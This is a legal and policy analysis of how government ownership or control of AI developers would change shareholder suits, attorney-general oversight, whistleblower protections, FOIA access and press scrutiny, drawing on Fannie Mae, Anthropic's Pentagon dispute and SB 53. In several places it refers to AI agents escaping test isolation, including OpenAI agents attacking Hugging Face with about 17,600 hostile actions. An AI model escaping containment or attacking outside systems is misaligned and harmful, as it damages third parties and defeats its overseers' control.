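OpenAI faces stronger oversight because it began as a charity. The public can't normally sue over misuse of a charity's assets, so state attorneys general do. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not opposing the plan. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. If the committee ordered a halt and executives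 released the model anyway, an attorney general could sue without showing that anyone had lost money.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, brought a private lawsuit seeking $150 billion to challenge the company's change of direction. A jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general weren't parties to the case, so the verdict doesn't limit their powers.

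### What happens when the state takes the shares

If the government buys every share or cancels them, the former shareholders can't bring a derivative suit over the developer's later conduct. They would usually lose the right to continue pending derivative suits too. In *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder who gives up the shares in a merger generally can't continue such a suit, because the claim belongs to the company and passes to its new owner. Here the new owner would be the government, which might not want a public trial of the managers it has just hired. Fraud claims survive because they belong to the individual investors who lost money.

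Former shareholders would mostly argue about the price paid for their shares. After Britain nationalized the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, a valuer decided that the shares were worth nothing. Shareholders challenged the valuation rules in the British courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost. Even if they had won, they would have received money but no say over how the state ran the bank.

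The securities laws largely exclude the federal government. Section 3(c) of the Securities Exchange Act, the statute behind Rule 10b-5, exempts federal departments, independent establishments and wholly owned lending agencies from any provision that doesn't specifically name them. An AI unit inside the Pentagon is clearly exempt, but a government AI corporation may not be, because it wouldn't be a lending agency and federal employment law excludes government corporations from its definition of independent establishments. Section 3(a)(2) of the Securities Act exempts from registration securities issued by the government or its instrumentalities. Investors in a federal AI corporation would therefore have no registration statement to sue over, although the SEC could still pursue some frauds.

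Congress can require disclosure from a government corporation. The Tennessee Valley Authority has no shareholders but sells bonds, and Congress makes it file regular reports with the SEC. But bondholders are a poor substitute for shareholders, because a careless test matters to them only if it threatens repayment.

The directors of a wholly owned government corporation answer to whoever can dismiss them. In August 2020, President Trump removed the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and the authority dropped the plan within days. A minister could use the same power to make a board spend more on safety or stop objecting to a rushed release.

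### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A conservatorship seems less severe for shareholders because their shares continue to exist. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the best-documented case because their shareholders have spent more than a decade in court over what they still own.

Both companies buy mortgages from lenders, and both had private shareholders when the housing market collapsed. In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and gave it the power to take them over. The agency did so on September 6, after both boards consented. A board that objected would have had 30 days to challenge the takeover in court, but the statute protects directors from shareholder suits if they consent in good faith. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. In return it got preferred stock paying a 10% dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of the common shares for almost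 nothing.

The most important clause for an AI developer gives the FHFA, when the conservatorship begins, all the rights and powers of the company "and of any stockholder, officer, or director" with respect to the company and its assets. Shareholders lost their votes, and the directors now owe their duties to the conservator. In *Kellmer v. Raines* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the clause also transferred to the FHFA the derivative suits that shareholders had already started against Fannie Mae's former leaders, so the FHFA replaced the shareholders as plaintiff.

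In August 2012, as the companies were returning to profit, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a quarterly payment of nearly all the companies' net worth, leaving them a small reserve. The companies paid the Treasury about $130 billion in 2013. In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017), an appeals court refused to undo the change, citing the statute's bar on restraining the conservator. The shareholders argued that they should be able to bring derivative claims because the FHFA would never sue itself. The court rejected that argument but let some of their contract claims for damages continue.

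The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). It held that the FHFA could act to benefit the public even when this wasn't best for the companies. It also held that the president must be free to dismiss the FHFA's director, and President Biden replaced the director the same day. In 2025 President Trump's appointee, Bill Pulte, removed more than a dozen of the two companies' directors and made himself chairman of both boards.

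One claim over the 2012 change succeeded. In August 2023, after an earlier jury had failed to agree, a jury in Washington awarded shareholders about $612 million. It found that the change had breached the promise of good faith implied in every contract, including the one between a company and its shareholders. Investors also kept their fraud claims over what Fannie Mae had told them before the takeover, and the company settled those claims for $170 million in 2015.

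If Congress copied the housing statute for an AI developer, shareholders could still sue for money their shares entitled them to and for losses from lies told before the takeover, but they couldn't sue the directors for ignoring escaped AI agents. A developer could try to narrow this gap now by writing its safety framework into the terms of its shares, for example by requiring a payment to shareholders if it abandons the framework. The 2023 verdict suggests that a damages claim under those terms might survive a takeover, though no court has considered such a claim.

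### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows how much a private company can do when the state wants it to drop a limit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

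In fall 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

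The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A formal designation followed in March, under a law Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the measures would cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

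Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under one of the statutes. She granted a permanent injunction but stressed that the department could choose another supplier.

On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still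 open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

The government has a reasonable case, because elected officials, unlike suppliers, are accountable for how the country fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a critical AI vendor keeping control over lawful military uses, but accepts that a company may decline the government's business. A private board needs only that freedom to decline to keep its pledge.

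Refusing can also make a government takeover more likely. According to the Cairo Review, if a leading developer refused certain uses, officials might not wait for the market to solve the problem and would look for legal powers to get what they wanted.

### Who could bring that case after a takeover

A minority state shareholding wouldn't by itself stop the board from suing, but the terms attached to it could. In the Intel deal, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel, it holds a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share with a veto over safety limits or lawsuits could let the state block the board on those matters without owning even 1% of the company.

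In a conservatorship like Fannie Mae's, only the conservator could decide to sue, and it would be suing the government that appointed it. Outsiders also have difficulty challenging the conservator in court. Judge Lin's injunction covers the FHFA, which had stopped using Claude, but not the agency's actions as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government argued that she had no power over those actions under the housing statute, and Anthropic didn't respond to that argument.

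AIG's shareholders couldn't easily take over the company's case against the government. The government acquired almost 80% of the insurer when it rescued the company in 2008, and a large shareholder, Starr International, later sued over the terms. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claims belonged to AIG. Its board had decided not to sue, even though the government had already sold its last shares.

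A government corporation would lack Anthropic's best arguments. The First Amendment protects private speakers against the government, so a corporation that is itself part of the government, as Amtrak is for constitutional purposes, could hardly complain that the president had punished its speech. The president could also replace the board before the corporation sued. Inside a department, the head of an AI unit could object and resign, but couldn't sue the president over the unit's contracts.

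Once nobody inside the developer can insist on a limit stricter than the law, outsiders have no legal ground to demand it. A civil-liberties group can challenge illegal surveillance if it finds someone the program has harmed, but the Pentagon was demanding *lawful* uses that Anthropic's limits ruled out.

The table assumes that the conservatorship follows the housing statute and that the government owns all of the government corporation.

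| Legal form | Securities fraud suits | Derivative and public benefit suits | Attorneys general's charitable oversight | Board's power to refuse the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company under direction | Holds, except where secrecy hides the breach | Holds, with the same exception | Holds | Weakens, because the state can retaliate |
| Private company with a minority state shareholding | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, unless the state has a veto |
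| Conservatorship | Weakens: investors keep old claims, but the conservator controls new disclosures | Lapses, because the conservator takes over the claims | Weakens: the charity survives but can't use its votes | Lapses |
| Government corporation | Lapses, unless it sells securities to the public | Lapses | Lapses over the developer | Lapses in practice |
| Agency unit | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses over the developer | Lapses |

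If the government bought OpenAI, the attorneys general would still supervise the Foundation and whatever it received for its shares. They could make sure the Foundation spent the money on its mission, but its safety committee could no longer stop the company.

### Whether developers would be safer without investors

Investors mostly want AI companies to move fast, so removing them might make a developer more careful. There is good evidence that they want speed. On October 2, 2026, an investor sued Alphabet because its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was late. Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, had told a conference in May, "Give us until next month to get it to you", according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026). The suit alleges that Alphabet hid disappointing training results, so a company could avoid such a suit by being candid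 about delays, though its share price would still fall.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and investors and staff campaigned for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research. Axios suggests that some investors may value Anthropic's stock less because of its public benefit duty.

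Some investors support limits. The Clearinghouse's docket shows that the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network were among a group of investors and business organizations that backed Anthropic in the Washington case. But these two invest partly for social reasons and aren't typical of Wall Street.

The second half of the argument is weaker, because a state owner has its own reasons to hurry. In the one documented fight over a developer's limits, the Pentagon wanted them removed and set a three-day deadline. A government might well be more cautious than shareholders would allow if it took over a developer to slow AI down, but probably not if it did so to stay ahead of China.

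Investors can also help keep developers honest about safety without caring about it themselves. A shareholder who wants faster releases still has a reason to sue if the company hid a serious accident and the share price collapsed. The risk of such a lawsuit gives executives a reason to tell the truth about their tests. A government that owns the whole company also loses money when an accident becomes public, but the officials who would have to sue over the cover-up may be the ones who ordered it.

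## Testing protection for employees who report danger

Regulators and investors can act on a broken pledge only if they learn about it, and the engineers who run the tests usually know first. They are more likely to speak up if the law forbids their employer to punish them for it. A government takeover would change which law applies to many of them. An engineer in an ordinary government office could have a wider right to report danger than she has now, while one in an intelligence agency could go to prison for reporting the same danger to a newspaper.

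### What protects a private developer's staff

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Most state laws protect only people who report lawbreaking (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*), but many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal.

California's SB 53 goes further for some employees. Under the text published by FindLaw, a "covered employee" may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers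 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts also covered contractors and board members, but that legislators narrowed the definition between September 2 and 5, 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that wider protection would let more people use the law unfairly against companies and put trade secrets at risk. But developers often hire contractors to test their models for dangers, so the narrower definition excludes some of the people best placed to notice a broken pledge.

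The statute lets covered employees report a danger before it hurts anyone, contrary to the San Francisco Public Press's further claim that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. The statute's list of harmful incidents helps define which employees are covered. The bigger obstacle is the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer who fears that an escaped agent will wreck one company's computers can't easily meet it.

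Employees who report a breach of the isolation pledge have an easier route to protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an older California statute protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation of law to a government agency or a responsible manager. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so an engineer who reports a broken promise in the framework is protected however small the danger. The older statute doesn't cover contractors or explicitly protect anyone who goes public. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

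New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

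Federal law also protects people who report fraud on investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies and of their contractors who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay to employees who suffer retaliation, and rewards of 10% to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Neither statute covers careless testing on its own, so the engineer would need reason to believe that the company had also misled its investors about it.

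The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would directly protect employees who report careless testing if the testing created a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. A worker dismissed for such a report could win reinstatement and double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee that month. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in October.

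### How publicity and law loosened OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. William Saunders, a former researcher, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

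Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, and within days OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues credit the media coverage for the reversal and write that the law offered "scant protection". In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements violated a rule against obstructing reports to the commission. That rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards. SB 53 later barred developers from using contracts to block protected reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents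 such agreements as a reason to pass Grassley's bill.

Publicity solved the immediate problem, since few outsiders could have challenged a contract whose existence was secret. Legislation makes it harder for a company to bring the practice back once reporters lose interest. But SB 53 doesn't mention the loss of equity, and it doesn't explicitly protect an employee who wants to warn the public, as Kokotajlo did.

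A government employer has no equity to take away, but it can impose secrecy agreements that courts will enforce for life.

### An engineer at a company under federal direction or in conservatorship

Suppose an engineer learns that her managers routinely leave test machines connected to the internet because disconnecting them adds a day to each test. The developer has publicly pledged to isolate every dangerous test. She reports the practice and loses her job.

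If the developer is a private company under federal direction, the engineer keeps her existing rights, but they may not cover reports of danger from a government project, because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful federal activity can be deadly, as nuclear tests in Nevada were. She could still report that the company had broken its framework, unless the federal contract overrode the duty to follow it.

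Two similar statutes also protect employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, one for contracts with civilian agencies and the other for contracts with the Pentagon and NASA. They forbid employers to punish employees who report problems such as gross mismanagement of a federal contract, violations of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, a contract official or a responsible manager, but not to the press.

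An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. If the agency denies relief or hasn't acted within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The employer can't require employees to waive these rights.

A developer that takes on federal work may therefore have to tolerate more whistleblowing. Some AI engineers may already have this protection, because the statutes don't expressly require the danger to come from the contract, although a court could require a connection between the two. The main exception is that the ordinary contractor statutes don't protect an engineer's report if she learned of the danger while working on a contract for an intelligence agency.

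In a conservatorship, the engineer still works for a company and would sue under the same state and federal laws. However, if Congress copied the housing statute's bar on restraining the conservator, a court might be able to award her back pay but not order her reinstatement. She couldn't rely on the Constitution instead. In *Herron*, a consultant alleged that Fannie Mae had ended her contract because she complained about mismanagement, and the court rejected her free-speech claim because Fannie Mae wasn't part of the government.

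### An engineer in the civil service

If the developer becomes an unclassified office in a department, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 applies. It covers current and former employees and job applicants in most career positions, but not contractors or members of the military, who have separate protections. It also excludes positions that involve making or advocating policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains.

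The Act protects a report if the employee reasonably believes it shows a violation of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The list doesn't include breaking a pledge. If a binding rule required staff to disconnect the machines, the engineer could report its violation. If the rule required only "appropriate isolation", she would have to report the situation as a substantial and specific danger instead. Vague rules therefore make it harder to report the agency, as well as to sue it.

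Courts judge the danger by how likely, imminent and severe the harm is. An engineer who could cite the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face would have strong evidence that escapes happen and do damage, and she wouldn't have to predict 50 casualties.

The Act can also protect employees who go to the press, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly do. In 2003 the air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights. The agency fired him because its regulations banned the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him because the Act's exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" didn't cover disclosures banned only by an agency's regulations. An AI agency therefore couldn't remove the protection just by writing a secrecy rule, though it could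 by properly classifying the information.

The Act's core protection against retaliation for whistleblowing also covers the staff of a government corporation, unless Congress takes the corporation out of the federal system, as it did with Amtrak. A bill that Grassley introduced in March 2026 would require these corporations' nondisclosure agreements to state that staff can report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, according to Government Executive's *New bills would extend whistleblower protections to more feds* (2026).

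Safety staff are harder to protect because reporting problems is their job. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor said his superiors had punished him for a memo warning that a police affidavit contained serious errors. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. An engineer who files a safety report at work is in the same position. If she writes to a newspaper as a private citizen, the Constitution may protect her, but a court will weigh her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in running smoothly. Employees of a private company have no First Amendment claim against their employer, so a government takeover adds a little protection.

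The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports made on the job, but employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must prove that the agency acted in reprisal, while others need only show that the report contributed to its decision. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, told Government Executive that a recent ruling had extended the higher standard to everyone whose job description lets them act on problems they find. A second Grassley bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4100* (2026), would restore equal treatment. Without it, an AI agency's internal safety team could have weaker protection than its accountants.

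### Who would hear the engineer's complaint

A civil servant must normally take a retaliation claim to the Office of Special Counsel before going to court. The office investigates and can ask the agency to remedy the retaliation. If it closes the case or 120 days pass, she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). She must show that her report contributed to the agency's action, and the agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. She can appeal the board's decision to a federal appeals court, but no jury hears the case at any stage.

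Congress designed the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to be independent of the president, but they have lost most of that independence since 2025. President Trump dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger in February 2025, and a court panel ruled against his attempt to return, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* (2025). The MSPB lacked a quorum for about half of 2025. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended the removal protection of FTC commissioners and cast doubt on the protection of many other officials, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The next day, the Court declined to hear a dismissed MSPB member's case (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

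The board has also narrowed its own role. In March 2026 it dismissed the appeals of two fired immigration judges. The Justice Department had cited only the president's constitutional powers in firing them, and the board held that it couldn't intervene when an agency relied on that authority, Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026) reported. According to Lawfare, the board stressed that the judges exercised independent judgment and discretion in an area of "significant consequences". The official who approves an AI model's release might fit that description, though a test engineer probably wouldn't.

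Courts may reverse this. A full federal appeals court agreed to review the board's decision, and in October Judge Jesse Furman ruled in a separate case that such firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*). Meanwhile, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), whose director works for the president, finalized rules in July that would move several other kinds of appeal from the board to OPM (Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

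Senior staff have lost more protection. In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 high-ranking civil servants into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which lets the government fire them for any reason (Hsu 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). They must take retaliation claims to their own agencies instead of the Office of Special Counsel. OPM director Scott Kupor says "the whistleblower protections are there", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* counters that protections without independent enforcement will be "merely symbolic".

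The order behind the category interprets policy work broadly enough to include handling unpublished proposals for regulations or guidance. The head of an AI unit's safety team, who drafts its testing policy, could easily qualify. The manager best able to confirm the engineer's account might therefore lose these rights even if she kept them.

### An engineer in an intelligence unit

The ordinary Act doesn't cover the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) or several other intelligence bodies, whose employees have separate channels. Under a 1998 statute, an employee can take an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

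The channel can fail even when a complaint is serious. In 2019 an inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president was credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year.

Intelligence agencies can't legally punish staff who use the official channels, but these rules don't let staff sue over retaliation. Staff complain within the agency and can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the agency head can reject the panel's recommendation.

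Agencies can also end a career by withdrawing a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the Navy had followed proper procedures but not whether the denial was justified. The same limit applies to other civil servants whose jobs require a clearance. Congress has since banned retaliation through clearance decisions, but employees must pursue such complaints within the executive branch.

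The engineer still can't speak freely after leaving. Intelligence staff usually agree to submit anything they write about their work for prepublication review, often for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim in court that the book revealed classified information, yet in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let it take all his profits. Courts have upheld the government's agreements for more than four decades, while OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements after a few days of bad press.

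If the engineer gave classified test logs to a reporter, she could also face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Courts haven't allowed defendants to argue that the public benefited from the leak. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison for sending a news site one report about Russian election hacking. A private developer's employee who leaks confidential logs risks dismissal, a lawsuit and sometimes a trade-secrets prosecution, but the law protects her if she shares trade secrets in confidence with the government. The intelligence engineer can safely report only to people authorized to receive secrets.

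In Britain, the developer's ownership matters less. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects both civil servants and private workers who report danger to health or safety, but it too excludes the intelligence services.

| Legal form | Main grounds for a protected report | Who decides a retaliation claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company under direction | Lawbreaking, fraud on investors, or danger to the public | Courts, after an agency review for contractor claims | Holds, but weakens for intelligence work |
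| Private company with a minority state shareholding | The same as before the state invested | Courts | Holds |
| Conservatorship | The same as before the takeover | Courts, perhaps without power to order reinstatement | Weakens |
| Government corporation | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or danger to the public, unless its charter provides otherwise | MSPB | Weakens in enforcement, despite wider grounds |
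| Unclassified agency unit | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or danger to the public | MSPB, or the agency itself for policy staff | Weakens in enforcement, despite wider grounds |
| Intelligence unit | An "urgent concern" reported through official channels | The agency, with a limited outside review | Weakens inside the channels and lapses outside them |

### How often whistleblowers win, and whether a takeover could help them

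Federal whistleblowers rarely win in formal proceedings. The Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, counted 3 wins and 226 losses for whistleblowers in the main federal appeals court for these cases between October 1994 and May 2012. The count covers only appeals decided on the merits, so it leaves out settlements and victories at earlier stages. It also predates a law that Congress passed in late 2012 to overturn several of the court's restrictive rulings.

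The Office of Special Counsel's annual reports for 2015 to 2018 show roughly 4,000 new complaints and 300 favorable outcomes a year, or about 7.5 outcomes for every 100 complaints. That isn't a success rate for whistleblowers, because the complaints include other kinds of mistreatment and one case can produce several favorable outcomes. All of these figures predate the changes of 2025 and 2026.

Private employees haven't done obviously better. The law professor Richard Moberly found that only 3.6% of Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers won at the first administrative stage during the law's first three years. The cases differ too much for a direct comparison, but they give little reason to think that a takeover would replace an effective remedy with a useless one.

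Becoming an unclassified agency could even help employees who report danger. An engineer in a state that protects only reports of lawbreaking would gain the right to report a substantial and specific danger, and might be able to take it to the press. An engineer in California would no longer have to show a breach of the framework or a risk of catastrophe. The law would protect more reports, but engineers would have to enforce that protection through officials whom the president can probably dismiss, against an agency the president also controls.

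The president could remove these added protections without asking Congress. The Whistleblower Protection Act lets him exclude any unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, provided he does so before the agency punishes the employee. He could exclude an AI unit that mainly analyzed intercepted messages much more easily than one that mainly sold models to the public or tested them for safety.

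## Testing press scrutiny and commercial reputation

Sovereign immunity doesn't stop a newspaper from reporting that a developer broke its pledge or a customer from cancelling a subscription, because neither needs permission or a legal claim. But reporters depend on information that a government can keep secret, and customers can hurt a developer only if it needs their money.

Even a government developer would find it hard to stop reporters from publishing a story they already had. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. A government takeover would mostly affect what reporters can find out.

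### How news of a broken pledge gets out

Some of the news comes from the developers themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations for similar incidents and disclosed what it found. The Midas Project drew the material for its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI's published safety report. A federal developer could publish the same kinds of information, but no state law could require it to.

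Former employees can also speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the labs were "gambling with our lives". Someone leaving an intelligence unit could go to prison for backing up such a statement with classified logs.

The same month, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such evaluators can warn and publish but can't stop anything. In a classified laboratory, they would need security clearances, and the government would decide what they could publish.

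Lawsuits expose documents that companies wouldn't publish voluntarily. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI produced years of private emails among its founders during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Many of those emails became public. People who sue the United States can also use discovery, but the government can withhold evidence under privileges that companies lack.

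Victims are the only source a takeover would barely affect. The logistics firm in Ohio could call a reporter no matter who ran the developer, as long as it could work out where the attack came from.

Ownership matters so much here because it affects what officials can classify. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, they can classify only information that is owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. They generally can't classify the logs of a private developer's commercial tests, but the government would own those logs if it bought the developer. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes or to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check whether they have obeyed it.

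### What the Freedom of Information Act would add

A takeover could also give outsiders a new right to request the developer's records. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Judges can order an agency to produce records it has improperly withheld, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in one such case.

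FOIA applies to government corporations but not to private companies, though it covers papers that private companies have given to an agency. Congress can change the terms for government corporations. Amtrak, for example, has to comply only in years when it receives a federal subsidy, and the Postal Service can withhold commercial information that a well-run business would keep private. A government AI corporation that sold subscriptions would probably ask for similar terms.

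A conservatorship is nearly as opaque as a private company. In *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011), a watchdog group filed a FOIA request for records of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's political donations. A federal appeals court accepted that the agency, as conservator, controlled the documents, but held that they weren't agency records because nobody at the agency had read or relied on them. A conservator could therefore avoid having to release a developer's test logs under FOIA by leaving them unread in the company's files.

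Whether an agency unit had to release records would depend on FOIA's exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Judges may inspect the documents privately, but they usually defer to the agency's explanation of the harm disclosure would cause. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. One such statute, passed in 1959, lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, so an AI unit inside the NSA could refuse most requests, even for unclassified records.

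Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but only if the agency obtained them from outside the government. It can cover test results that a private developer shares with officials today. If the developer's engineers became federal employees, their new results would no longer come from outside the government, and the agency would need another exemption to withhold them.

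An AI agency would often withhold records under Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers drafts and internal advice. Agencies use it so freely that requesters call it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. In *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), an environmental group requested draft opinions in which federal biologists had concluded that a proposed rule on power plants would endanger protected species. The Supreme Court let the government withhold them because they weren't the agency's final view. On the same ground, an AI agency could withhold a draft evaluation in which staff found a model unsafe, if managers changed the plan for the model before anyone finalized the evaluation.

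Requesters also wait a long time. An agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a request, but the government's backlog exceeded 200,000 requests at the end of fiscal year 2022. In an *Amended answer* (2026) to one lawsuit, the government admitted that the departments of Homeland Security, Justice and War hadn't decided ten requests from October 17, 2025 when the requester sued. America First Legal (2026) sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, over a request from December 2025. The office had acknowledged the request within a week but sent nothing after that.

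Large requests take even longer. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the FBI's policy of processing 500 pages a month for each request. At that pace, an agency would need almost three years to process its log of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, if the log filled one page for each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions.

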